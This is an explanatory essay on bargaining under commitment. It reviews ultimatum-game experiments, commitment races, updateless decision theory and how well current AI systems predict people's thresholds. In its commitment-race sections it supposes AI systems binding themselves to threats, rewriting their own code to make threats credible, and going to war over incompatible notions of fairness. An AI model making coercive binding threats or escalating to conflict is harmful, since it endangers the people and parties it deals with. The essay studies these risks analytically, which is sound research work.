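A ban would also affect naive and sophisticated buyers differently. Suppose the ban made the seller in the two-month example charge 50 both times. If all buyers were naive, their total gain would rise from 22 to 25, and the seller's revenue would fall from 57 to 50. If all were sophisticated, their gain would fall from 32.5 to 25, and the seller's revenue would rise from 45 to 50, because the ban would give the seller a commitment it couldn't make on its own. Today's shoppers are probably closer to naive, since few know when a seller is tracking them or how it uses the data.

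Enforcement would be difficult under either approach. A shop could set a high list price and offer each customer a different discount, leaving regulators to decide which discounts are genuine. Shopping agents can also reveal what their users would pay without disclosing any particular piece of personal data. The FTC's draft covers prices based on inferences about willingness to pay, but regulators would still have to show that a seller had inferred this from a conversation and used it to set the price.

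## What do people do when their lowest acceptable offer is visible?

Laboratory experiments are the most direct test of the commitment result, because experimenters can ask people for their thresholds, enforce them and show them to the other side. Sales records show only which prices people accepted, not how much more they would have paid. In theory, responders with visible, binding thresholds should take nearly all of the surplus. In experiments, responders do gain when their thresholds are visible, but most ask for only about half of the surplus, and many proposers refuse to give them more.

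### When proposers can look for free

Poulsen and Tan had each responder commit to a lowest acceptable offer while the proposer decided whether to see it. Looking was free, so in theory every proposer should look and responders should demand almost everything.

As the experiment went on, more proposers looked at the other side's lowest acceptable offer, and more of them used it to earn as much as they could. But most of those who looked would match it only if it was half of the money or less. If it was higher, they offered too little and both sides got nothing. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports that a third of proposers chose not to look, and that they offered half.

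Responders set higher thresholds and earned more than in a version where proposers could not see the thresholds. Poulsen's evolutionary model also predicts this when information is free. But responders gained less than theory predicts, and proposers lost only a little. In a working paper on the experiment, Poulsen and Tan (2004) described some proposers as using the information in a "self-servingly fair" way. These proposers offered very little to responders with low thresholds and insisted on an equal split only to protect their own half.

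More deals failed when proposers could choose to look at the responder's lowest acceptable offer. A responder who demanded 60% would get nothing from a proposer who offered half without looking, and usually nothing from one who looked.

### When responders can bind themselves

Responders in that experiment could not be sure that anyone would see their thresholds. Chlaß and Miettinen removed this doubt in an experiment where pairs bargained over 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. 288 students in Jena, Germany, played 16 rounds with a new partner each time. A third played the ordinary game with hidden thresholds. Another third played a version where the proposer saw the responder's binding commitment before making an offer. In the remaining version, both players committed at the same time and saw each other's commitments before the proposer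 made an offer.

A selfish responder whose commitment is visible should ask for 10 euros, or for 9 to give the proposer some reason to agree, but nobody asked for 10. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that responders asked for about 6.4 euros on average across the two versions with commitments. Their statistical model treats a commitment of 6 as anywhere between 6 and 7, so the true average was probably closer to 6, which is an even split.

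Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that these responders were less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary game, who were in the mirror-image position. This is true of the total amounts demanded, since proposers tried to keep an average of 7.2 of the 12 euros, or 60%. But a proposer gets 2 euros even without a deal, so keeping 7.2 means taking 5.2 of the 10-euro surplus. Responders who asked for 6 euros therefore demanded slightly more of the surplus. Proposers' demands varied more, though, and seven people proposed to keep 10 euros or more a total of 39 times.

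The table shows what Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates imply for the end of the experiment, after people had learned how others behaved.

| Who can commit | Proposer earns | Responder earns | Chance of a deal, compared with the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary game) | €5.9 | €3.6 | – |
| Responder only | €5.7 | €5.9 | 21 percentage points higher |
| Both | €6.1 | €6.0 | 26 percentage points higher |

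The earnings in the last row add up to slightly more than 12 euros because they come from fitted trends rather than raw averages. When only responders could commit, they earned 2.3 euros more than in the ordinary game, while proposers earned 0.2 less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So nearly all of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Proposers who could see a commitment of 6 knew what the responder would accept. In the ordinary game they had to guess, and they made no fewer costly mistakes as the rounds went on.

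This result is much weaker than the reversal that theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but they found no significant difference in their comparison over all 16 rounds.

### When both sides commit

In theory, proposers in this game gain nothing by committing. They see the responder's committed minimum before making an offer, so they can match it. If they have already committed to keeping too much to meet that minimum, the deal fails. A selfish responder who understands this should ignore the proposer's ability to commit and ask for 10 as before.

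Proposers committed even though, in theory, their commitments were useless. By the last rounds, almost everyone in both roles was asking for 5 or 6 euros, and nearly every pair reached a deal. Compared with when only responders could commit, responders asked for about 0.3 euros less, fewer of them tried to get more than half, and proposers earned about 0.4 euros more. The proposers' commitments may therefore have helped them by making responders more cautious.

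Chlaß and Miettinen point out that an even split is an equilibrium here if everyone expects it. A proposer who is sure the responder will ask for 6 loses nothing by committing to 6 as well. Committing is a mistake only if the responder might ask for something else.

### How far people push a visible demand

In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) had one player demand part of 100 points and varied the probability that a second player would see the demand. Both players knew this probability. If the second player saw the demand, they could accept or refuse it. Otherwise they made their own, and both players got nothing if the two demands added up to more than 100. The first player's demand works like a lowest acceptable offer, because a second player who sees it can only accept it or lose the deal.

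The game has many equilibria, so the researchers used risk dominance, a rule that selects the equilibrium that is safest when players are unsure what others will do. This rule predicts a demand of 100/(2 − *w*), where *w* is the chance that the second player sees the demand. Sixty people, mostly economics and business students in Berlin, played 60 rounds each.

| Chance that the demand is seen | Predicted demand | Average demand | Refusals when seen | Failed deals when not seen |
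|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 | 11% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 22% | 43% |

People demanded more when the other player was more likely to see their demand, but the increase was about a fifth of what the theory predicts. The gap didn't close with practice, because demands fell as the sessions went on. An even split was the most common demand at every level of visibility.

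The Copenhagen experiment described earlier, in which the second player could refuse to see the first player's demand, helps explain this caution. Poulsen and Roos (2009) report in *Do People Make Strategic Moves* that the share of second players who refused to look rose from under 40% in the first round to over 85% by the end. Those who openly refused earned 46.3 points on average, compared with 31.2 for those who looked. A first player who knew the other would look could in theory have demanded 99, but the average demand was 63.3.

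Even a selfish first player probably had little reason to ask for more than an even split. In a version where second players always saw the demand, about 22% of them responded to a demand of 65 by asking for more than the remaining 35, which left both with nothing. The share was 32% for a demand of 70, 35% for 75 and 70% for 80. At these rates, a first player would earn an average of about 51 points by demanding 65, 48 by demanding 70, 49 by demanding 75 and 24 by demanding 80. An even split that always succeeded would earn 50.

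Responders also seem to get less than theory predicts when their advantage comes from being able to wait. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports an experiment in which a proposer could keep improving an offer after each refusal. In theory, a selfish proposer should end up with the smallest possible share, but the proposers got more.

### Partial commitments and delegates

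In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, the software enforced every commitment. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose how strong their commitment was. Each responder announced a minimum offer and a penalty they would pay for accepting less, and the proposer saw both before making an offer.

Suppose a responder announces a threshold of 60 and faces a penalty of 20 for accepting less. If the proposer offers 30, the responder can accept, pay the penalty and keep 10, whereas rejecting would leave nothing. The commitment therefore rules out only offers below 20. For a threshold of 60 to be fully credible, the penalty has to be about 60.

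Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty large enough to commit them, even though proposers offered more to those who did. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose a smaller one. Telling responders the proposer's minimum in advance did not seem to change how they committed, which counts against the explanation that they chose smaller penalties so they could back down if the proposer also had a high minimum.

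A partial commitment might sway a proposer who looks only at the announced threshold. But a selfish proposer who can predict the responder in the example would offer 21, knowing the responder will accept it. After paying the penalty of 20, the responder would keep 1. A weak commitment could therefore leave responders worse off than no commitment if they would otherwise have refused low offers.

Schelling also suggested bargaining through an agent who has no authority to concede. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested delegates in the ultimatum game. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, responders gained by sending a delegate if the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. But if the proposer could not see the delegation, responders got a smaller share than without a delegate, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers.

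Proposers who sent delegates also got a larger share, although a proposer doesn't need a delegate as a commitment. Perhaps responders blamed the proposer less for an offer that someone else made, or didn't want to punish the delegate.

### When not knowing is an excuse

Conrads and Irlenbusch tested whether a proposer can gain by not knowing what an offer is worth to the responder. Their 592 participants in Cologne each played one round. The proposer chose between option A, which paid the proposer 6 euros, and option B, which paid 4. A computerized coin toss decided whether the responder would get 1 euro from A and 5 from B, or the reverse. The responder always knew the result and could refuse the offer, in which case both got nothing.

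The table shows how many responders were willing to accept option A when it gave them only 1 euro, depending on what the proposer knew. In the last two rows, a proposer who tried to find out succeeded only half the time.

| What the proposer knew about the responder's payoff | Responders willing to accept 1 euro |
|---|---|
| Knew it automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Had no way to know it | 15 of 16 (94%) |
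| Chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to find out and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Didn't know, either by choice or because the attempt failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Proposers who couldn't know the responder's payoff earned 5.69 euros on average, compared with 5.19 for those who knew it automatically. Choosing not to know also raised earnings when responders couldn't tell whether the ignorance was deliberate. In that version, proposers who didn't know earned 5.20 euros, and those who found out earned 4.83. Some of the groups are very small, and the difference between 7 of 12 and 14 of 35 could easily be chance.

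Conrads and Irlenbusch attribute the results to what responders thought the proposer intended. An offer of 1 euro seems less insulting from someone who didn't know it was only 1 euro. Some proposers planned on this. One wrote afterwards, "I did not reveal to have an excuse for offering option A".

The proposer gains this advantage only because responders forgive harm that wasn't intended. Refusing option A costs the responder the same 1 euro in every version, and the proposer hasn't ruled anything out. A committed bargainer, by contrast, gets a better deal because the other side would lose too much by holding out.

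*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2023) describes a bargaining experiment with 374 people. A buyer valued a product at 70 or 90 units, and it cost the seller 10 or 30 units to supply, with each value equally likely. The buyer named a price, which the seller accepted or refused. Sellers with high costs showed the same kind of forgiveness, as they were more willing to accept an unfair price if the buyer couldn't have known their costs.

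Buyers in the experiment never gained from knowing the seller's cost, and they did worse with this knowledge if the seller also knew how much the buyer valued the product. In theory, knowing the cost should help a selfish buyer. A buyer who doesn't know it does best to offer 30, because an offer of 10 would fail half the time. Knowing the cost lets the buyer offer 10 to sellers with low costs, which saves 10 units on average.

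Knowing a seller's reservation value was therefore not enough for a buyer to extract the surplus, because sellers cared about fairness as well as costs. Buyers may not anticipate this. In a related experiment reported in *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* (Gehrig, Güth and Levínský, 2003), proposers greatly overvalued information about what responders could get without a deal.

### Why people stop at about half

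Many people dislike unequal outcomes, which would draw both demands and offers towards an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that this dislike is enough to explain the results, because it should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game as much as responders who could commit. Their objection is weaker if we compare shares of the surplus instead of shares of the money. But that comparison still doesn't explain why responders' commitments clustered tightly around half when proposers' demands did not.

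People may also make mistakes, especially when a mistake costs little. If a responder asks for 10 euros, the proposer gets 2 with or without a deal and has no reason to be careful. A responder who expects such mistakes should ask for less. Chlaß and Miettinen find that such mistakes can explain responders' commitments when only responders can commit. They don't explain why proposers with the same option committed to half, since proposers should wait and match responders' commitments if they can't predict them.

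They favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity, the tendency to repay kindness and punish unkindness. A responder who asks for 10 leaves the proposer no outcome they would like, which invites spite, while a responder who asks for 6 leaves a reasonable one. The other is a concern for equal opportunity, meaning that people care how much real choice each side has. If both commit to 6, each can only accept or refuse an even split, so neither has more power.

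Chlaß and Miettinen also gave the students a test of moral reasoning. Those who tended to reason about equal rights behaved more as the equal-opportunity explanation predicts. This is some evidence for that explanation, but the two explanations predict such similar behavior that the bargaining results don't show which is right.

Responders might also ask for half purely out of self-interest. If a commitment to 6 euros always succeeds, a commitment to 7 is better only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time, and one to 9 only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. Poulsen and Tan found that most informed proposers would not offer more than half. A selfish responder who expected this would ask for 6, just as a fair-minded one would. Only the selfish responder would ask for more after learning that the proposer would always give way.

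### If the predictor has no sense of fairness

A predictor that cares only about its own payoff would accept 3 euros out of 12 if the alternative were 2. Responders who ask for half because they fear a refusal could therefore learn to ask for 9. Those who ask for half because they think it is fair would presumably continue to do so, leaving the predictor with 6.

People who don't know about the prediction would do much worse. By the end of Chlaß and Miettinen's ordinary game, responders' hidden thresholds averaged between 3 and 4 euros. A predictor who offered each responder exactly their threshold would keep more than 8 euros on average. Knowing about the prediction and being able to commit would therefore be worth more than 2 euros to a typical responder who asked for 6, and more than 5 to one who asked for 9.

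Conrads and Irlenbusch's results show how a selfish predictor could also exploit differences between people. Of the 35 responders whose proposers chose to find out their payoffs, 14 would have accepted 1 euro, and all would have accepted 5. Almost all the proposers chose the option that gave the responder 5 euros and themselves 4, partly because they couldn't tell who would refuse 1 euro. A predictor who could tell would offer 1 euro to the 14, keeping 6, and offer 5 to the rest. The predictor's average earnings would rise from 4 euros to 4.8, while the responders' would fall from 5 to 3.4.

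But a predictor known to understand exactly what each offer means to the responder cannot claim ignorance. Responders were least forgiving of proposers who had chosen to find this out. If they judged a predictor the same way, their lowest acceptable offers might rise even without strategic planning.

Responders in these experiments entered their lowest acceptable offer as a number, so no one had to infer it from their behaviour. In most of the experiments, the software then enforced that minimum. Outside the laboratory, a responder facing a good predictor would have to stick to their minimum without such enforcement, and Chen and colleagues found that most people chose to keep the option of backing down.

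## What happens when the predictor can commit as well?

A responder with a visible, binding threshold of 99 gets 99 of the 100 units, because the proposer prefers 1 unit to nothing. This assumes that the proposer waits to see the threshold and then takes whatever is left. A proposer that can also commit has other options.

### How a predictor can avoid giving in

The predictor can refuse to look, which helped in Poulsen's Copenhagen experiment when the other player could see the refusal. An experimenter can show everyone that a player hasn't looked, but a company that has been collecting your data for years would find it hard to prove that it hasn't.

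The predictor can also commit first. If it binds itself to offer no more than 30, and you learn this before you choose a threshold, you do best to choose 30 or less.

The predictor can instead adopt a general policy of never rewarding tough thresholds, such as offering at most 50 to anybody. It loses least when it refuses the most extreme demands. If it turns down a responder with a threshold of 99, it loses only the 1 unit it would have kept, compared with 40 units for a threshold of 60.

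These moves work only if you know about them when you choose your threshold. So a predictor that wants to deter tough thresholds must be predictable itself, at least about these moves.

If both sides commit without knowing what the other has done, they may end up with no deal. Suppose you and the predictor are dividing 100. You commit to refusing anything under 70, and the predictor, before making its prediction, commits to keeping at least 70. No offer can satisfy both demands, so each side gets nothing, though either could have had 30 by accepting the other's demand.

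The table shows what happens if each side either commits to demanding 70 or stays flexible. A flexible side accepts 30 from a committed one, and two flexible sides split the money evenly. Each cell lists your payoff first.

| | Predictor stays flexible | Predictor demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| You stay flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| You demand 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. If neither side knows what the other will do, demanding 70 yields more on average than staying flexible, as long as the other side's chance of demanding 70 is below 40%. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each demands 70 exactly 40% of the time. The deal then fails 16% of the time and each side averages 42, compared with 50 if both always stayed flexible. Larger demands make the outcome worse. If the choice were between staying flexible and demanding 90, each side would demand 90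 in 80% of cases, 64% of deals would fail, and each side would average 18.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to any credible threat themselves. When two such agents bargain, each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to.

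Winning this race depends more on what each agent knows when it chooses than on which one commits earlier in time. An agent loses if it already knows that the other side will hold firm, because its best reply is then to give way. This can happen just by thinking about the other side, so an agent has a reason to commit before thinking very hard, when it is also most likely to commit to something foolish. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner.

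In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet, discover the difference, and go to war.

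Both definitions are reasonable, and in the ordinary 100-unit bargain both give an even split. But suppose the other side has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution still gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for you and 33 for the other side. If you are committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other side is committed to the Nash solution, you demand 67 and it demands 50. The demands add up to 117, so there is no deal, even though each side asked only for what it thought was fair.

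People rarely end up in this position, partly because they worry about their reputations and partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which toddlers can't carry out. An AI system that could rewrite its own code might be able to make almost any threat binding. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

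### Updateless reasoning

Some theorists hope that a better account of rational choice would remove the need to race. Updateless decision theory recommends following the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation. For example, suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. After you see heads, paying just costs you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

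Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, applies this kind of reasoning to a bargain over $10. Suppose an ordinary proposer can simulate an updateless responder. The responder's best policy is to reject anything under $9, since the proposer will foresee this and offer $9. The responder would follow this policy even if it saw a lower offer. It gets the benefit of a commitment without the bet or powerless agent in Schelling's examples, as long as the proposer can tell how it reasons.

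Two updateless agents can't do this to each other. Yudkowsky wrote that the situation then seems to turn into "precommitment warfare", in which neither side has an obvious advantage, and that nobody had derived a formal solution.

### When the better predictor does worse

A puzzle called "agent simulates predictor" shows how an updateless agent might lose to a much weaker reasoner. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015 and credited to Slepnev. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this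 and writes 1, as the human expected.

Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could harm an agent in this way. If the agent is making a mistake, it is treating the human's 9 as a fixed fact to which it can only respond. But the human wrote 9 because of how they expected the agent to respond. If the agent's policy were to write 5 whatever it predicted, and the human knew this, the human would do best to write 5 too.

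This doesn't completely solve the puzzle. A human who has the wrong idea about the agent will still write 9, and an agent that insists on 5 will then get nothing instead of $1. Insisting on 5 helps the agent only against people whose choice depends on its policy. Simulating the human once reveals the number 9, but the agent also needs to know what the human would have written if it were known for a different policy.

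### Do updateless agents escape the race?

The optimistic argument is that committing to an unfair demand helps only if the other side gives in, so nobody gains by committing first if capable agents predictably refuse. Yudkowsky argues that you should not reliably offer $9 to a robot that rejects anything less, at least if you think somebody designed it that way, because doing so would give everyone a reason to build such robots. If a field yields an unfairly small harvest, you should still take it, because nobody made the field poor to get more out of you.

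*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes a related argument about superintelligent AI systems. An agent that blindly insists on getting everything is either stupid or was created by something more intelligent. In the second case, other agents will deal with its creator instead.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that updateless reasoning prevents some careless commitments. For example, an agent that hadn't thought of another definition of fairness could take it into account later. But two updateless agents may still make incompatible demands. Each avoids letting its demand depend on the other's, because that would weaken its position. They are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

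In the game with demands of 70, an agent that thinks there is a 30% chance the other side will demand 70 should demand 70 itself. If both agents start with this belief, both demand 70 and the deal fails. Checking the belief first would help them avoid this, but an agent known to check and then give way gives the other side a reason to demand 70.

Two identical agents could avoid the problem, since each would know that the other will make the same choice. But accepting the same decision theory isn't enough, because two agents that accept it might still start with different expectations, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They might also have to bargain before they have become very good at it.

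The objection seems correct. Refusing to reward unfair demands deters only those who foresee the refusal and respond to it, and the optimists have not proved that every capable agent will do both. But according to the 2023 critique, smart agents will probably still avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. The two sides mainly disagree about how confident we should be that agents will avoid such conflict.

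### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky also proposed a policy that discourages unfair offers without destroying every deal in which the two sides disagree. Suppose you think 50 is fair, but the proposer offers you 20 and keeps 80 if you accept. If you accept with probability 50/80, or 62.5%, the proposer averages 50, the same as it would have kept by making a fair offer. If you accept slightly less often, the proposer averages less than 50 and would have done better to offer you half.

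In Yudkowsky's example formula, rescaled to 100 units, the responder accepts an offer *q* below 50 with probability (50/(100 − *q*))^1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the proposer's average payoff falls slightly as the offer gets worse. The last column of the table gives acceptance rates from an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Chance of accepting | Proposer's average | Responder's average | People who accept |
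|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 96% |
| 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 79% |
| 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 27% |
| 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 20% |

People in the experiment treated an offer of 40 much as the formula recommends but were far harsher towards lower offers. A firm threshold of 50 is harsher still, because both sides get nothing even if the proposer offers 49 by mistake.

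Yudkowsky's page from August 2016 appears to contain the first explicit statement of the policy, although he thought economists might well have suggested something similar before. The underlying idea comes from his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which recommends accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than it would from a fair one. The post suggests that each side make a series of concessions, each reducing both sides' payoffs, until they meet. It doesn't mention accepting at random. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized this idea in a model where each player has a set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitation.

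A predictor can use the mirror image of the policy against responders with tough thresholds. If it thinks 50 is fair and foresees a threshold of 90, it can offer 90 slightly less than 55.6% of the time and otherwise make a lower offer, which the responder will refuse. The responder averages just under 50 and would have done better with a threshold of 50. The predictor averages about 5.6 against such a responder, 4.4 less than if it always offered 90. But if responders know about the policy, few will choose a threshold of 90, and the commitment result no longer holds even though the predictor still predicts every threshold perfectly.

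Unlike a firm threshold, random refusal protects you only if the predictor can't foresee how the random choice will turn out, as in matching pennies. Suppose you draw a random number and use it to decide which offers to accept. A predictor that foresees the number can find the lowest offer you will accept this time, which is 1 unit about half the time. It would keep about 84 units on average, compared with 50 if you held a firm threshold of 50.

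### When people disagree about what is fair

The policy does fairly well in the earlier example, where one side can use no more than 50 units. Suppose you offer the split you think is fair, 67 for you and 33 for the other side, but the other side thinks it should get 50. If it accepts with probability just under 75%, you average just under 50 and it averages about 25. About a quarter of the deals fail, whereas all of them would fail if both sides insisted on what they thought was fair.

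In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks is fair for it. You would be certain to get 50 and the other side 33, and only 17 units would be wasted. But your own idea of fairness would affect only the other side's payoff. You could threaten to cut its share without reducing your own, and a slightly spiteful agent would cut it even with nothing to gain. Random refusal at least gives both sides a small reason not to exaggerate.

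How well the policy works also depends on what other responders do. Suppose a proposer can't tell responders apart and must make everyone the same offer. If it offers 20, responders who follow the formula leave it with an average of 49.8, so fewer than one in a hundred responders need to always accept 20 for that to be a better offer than 50. If a tenth always accept, the others have to accept less than 58% of the time to make 50 the better offer, and if half always accept, less than 25% of the time. Once more than 62.5% always accept, 20 is the better offer even if the others refuse it every time. Yudkowsky makes a similar point and suggests that it might explain why people refuse low offers so often.

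A predictor that predicts each responder individually removes this difficulty for responders who stand firm. It offers them 50 and offers the others as little as they will accept.

All of this assumes that the proposer adjusts its offer to the responder's policy. As noted in the 2023 critique, a proposer in a commitment race has the same reason as the responder not to let its choice depend on the other side's. If the proposer has already bound itself to offer 20 to everybody, refusing at random only lowers the responder's average payoff from 20 to 12.4.

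### What economic models predict

Economists have studied bargains in which both sides can commit since Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) credits that paper as the first formal version of Schelling's idea. Pei also summarizes a bleak result from Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), that the only commitment worth making is a demand for everything.

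To see why, suppose that committing costs 1 unit and that two flexible sides split the 100 units evenly. Nobody would pay to demand 50 or less, since a flexible side already gets 50 from another flexible side. So if the other side commits, it demands more than 50. Now compare a demand for 60 with a gamble that demands 100 with probability 60% and stays flexible otherwise. Against a flexible opponent, the demand for 60 earns 59 after the cost, while the gamble earns 79.4 on average. Against a committed opponent, the demand for 60 clashes with the opponent's demand and loses 1 unit, while the gamble loses that unit only 60% of the time and otherwise gets whatever the opponent leaves. The gamble is better in both cases, and the same argument works for any other demand below 100.

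If both sides can commit, one may demand everything while the other stays flexible and gets nothing. If the two sides behave alike, each demands everything 98% of the time, about 96% of deals fail, and each side averages 1 unit.

Students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment behaved quite differently when both sides could commit, and nearly all ended up asking for about half. Pei shows how moderate demands can make sense for selfish players who bargain with each other repeatedly. In Pei's model, two flexible players divide the surplus the way they last divided it, so every agreement sets a precedent. If you stay flexible once and the other side takes everything, it will probably keep nearly everything from then on. It is therefore worth giving up a little in each round to commit to half.

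The players won't both commit to demanding half every time, because a player who was sure the other would do so could stay flexible and save the cost of committing. But if one player always stayed flexible, the other would demand everything. So each player randomizes between demanding half, demanding everything and staying flexible. If both are patient and the cost of committing is low, they almost always demand half.

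For example, suppose a player's benefit is the square root of its share, a payoff in the next round counts for 99% as much as one now, and committing reduces a player's payoff by 1% of the benefit of having everything. Pei's formulas imply that each player demands half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time and almost never demands everything. Pei proves that such equilibria exist, but players could also end up in worse ones. Precedents also can't explain the students' behaviour, because the students had a new partner in every round.

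In both these models, commitments can't be undone. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets bargainers back down with a penalty. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to stick to its own or accept what the other has left it. A side that backs down loses an extra *k* units for every unit it concedes. If neither backs down, they try again in the next round, though both would rather agree sooner.

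An extreme demand can backfire in this model. If you have demanded all 100 units and the other side unexpectedly asks for 1, you would rather concede that unit and accept the penalty than wait another round. Your demand leaves the other side with nothing if it backs down, so it has a reason to hold firm.

Dutta finds that bargainers who always avoid outcomes that are worse for both of them reach a deal immediately. If they are equally patient and *k* is 1 for both, each gets between 33 and 67 units. If *k* is 9 for both, each gets between 47 and 53. As the costs of backing down become very large, only one division remains possible. It favours the side with the higher cost, so if your cost per unit is twice the other side's, you get two-thirds. Being more patient also increases your share.

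So a predictor that could back down with little penalty would be at a disadvantage. If it faced almost no penalty for conceding and you faced a penalty of 9 units for every unit you conceded, you would get at least about 90 of the 100 units. To do better, the predictor would have to increase its own penalty for conceding. Dutta assumes that both sides know all of these penalties, but a commitment race is most dangerous when they don't know them.

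### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment depends on what the other side has committed to. Suppose two AI systems can read each other's code, and both run the same program, which cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Both then cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program. According to the 2023 critique, this solves problems where both sides want the same outcome but don't trust each other to do their part. It doesn't settle whether you get 70 units or 30, since each side could write a program that cooperates only on its own terms.

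A more modest approach leaves the demands alone and makes a clash less harmful. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever their original strategies were. The sides need not agree on what is fair, and neither loses bargaining power. For example, two sides could agree in advance that if both demand 70 units, each will get 20 instead of nothing.

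Such an agreement helps only if it doesn't make the sides more aggressive. In the earlier equilibrium, each side demanded 70 in 40% of cases and averaged 42. If they kept demanding 70 that often, the agreement would raise the average to 45.2. But each side now loses less in a clash, so demanding 70 is more attractive. In the new equilibrium, each side demands 70 two-thirds of the time, they clash 44% of the time, and each averages 36.7, which is less than they averaged without the agreement.

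Each side therefore also has to promise not to demand more than it would have without the agreement. This is hard to verify, because the other side would have to know what you would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely on commitments the other side can check afterwards. They find efficient ways to tell, in some cases, whether such an improvement exists, but prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

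DiGiovanni warns that AI systems might not adopt these agreements even where they would help everyone. An AI system or its overseers could first lock in a commitment that rules the agreements out, so they may have to be in place before the race begins.

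## How well do current AI systems read and out-bargain people?

To leave you with no more than your threshold, an AI system has to work out that threshold and get you to settle there. Current models are uneven at both. They predict groups better than individuals, and they often fail to get a better deal even when they know the other side's threshold. But one model has beaten trained negotiators on price.

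### Predicting groups and individuals

A proposer who has to make everyone the same offer only needs to know how often each offer succeeds. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether AI could reproduce the spread of human choices in five economic games, including both roles in the ultimatum game. They compared eight language models with ten "decision models", a newer kind of AI that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. The language models were better at picking the most common human answer, but they picked it too often. The four strongest decision models came closer to the real spread in 79 of 80 comparisons.

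The same study used an experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard job and a more flexible one. As the pay gap changed, applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other. The best decision models reproduced this gradual shift, but the language models switched abruptly. A seller who relied on the language models might conclude that nearly everyone has the same threshold.

Knowing the exact spread doesn't show where one person falls within it. To test individual prediction, researchers build "digital twins", which are language models that receive a long record of one person's answers and predict that person's other answers. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the twin predicts people's answers as well as they reproduce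 them. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on a survey of social attitudes, compared with 0.74 for twins given only basic demographic facts. On economic games, the interview-based twins scored only 0.66.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from more than 500 answers per person. They were right 71.7% of the time, or about 88% of the human standard. But a twin can reach accuracy like this with little information about the individual. If 70% of people refuse an offer of 20, a model that predicts refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time but can't identify the people who would accept.

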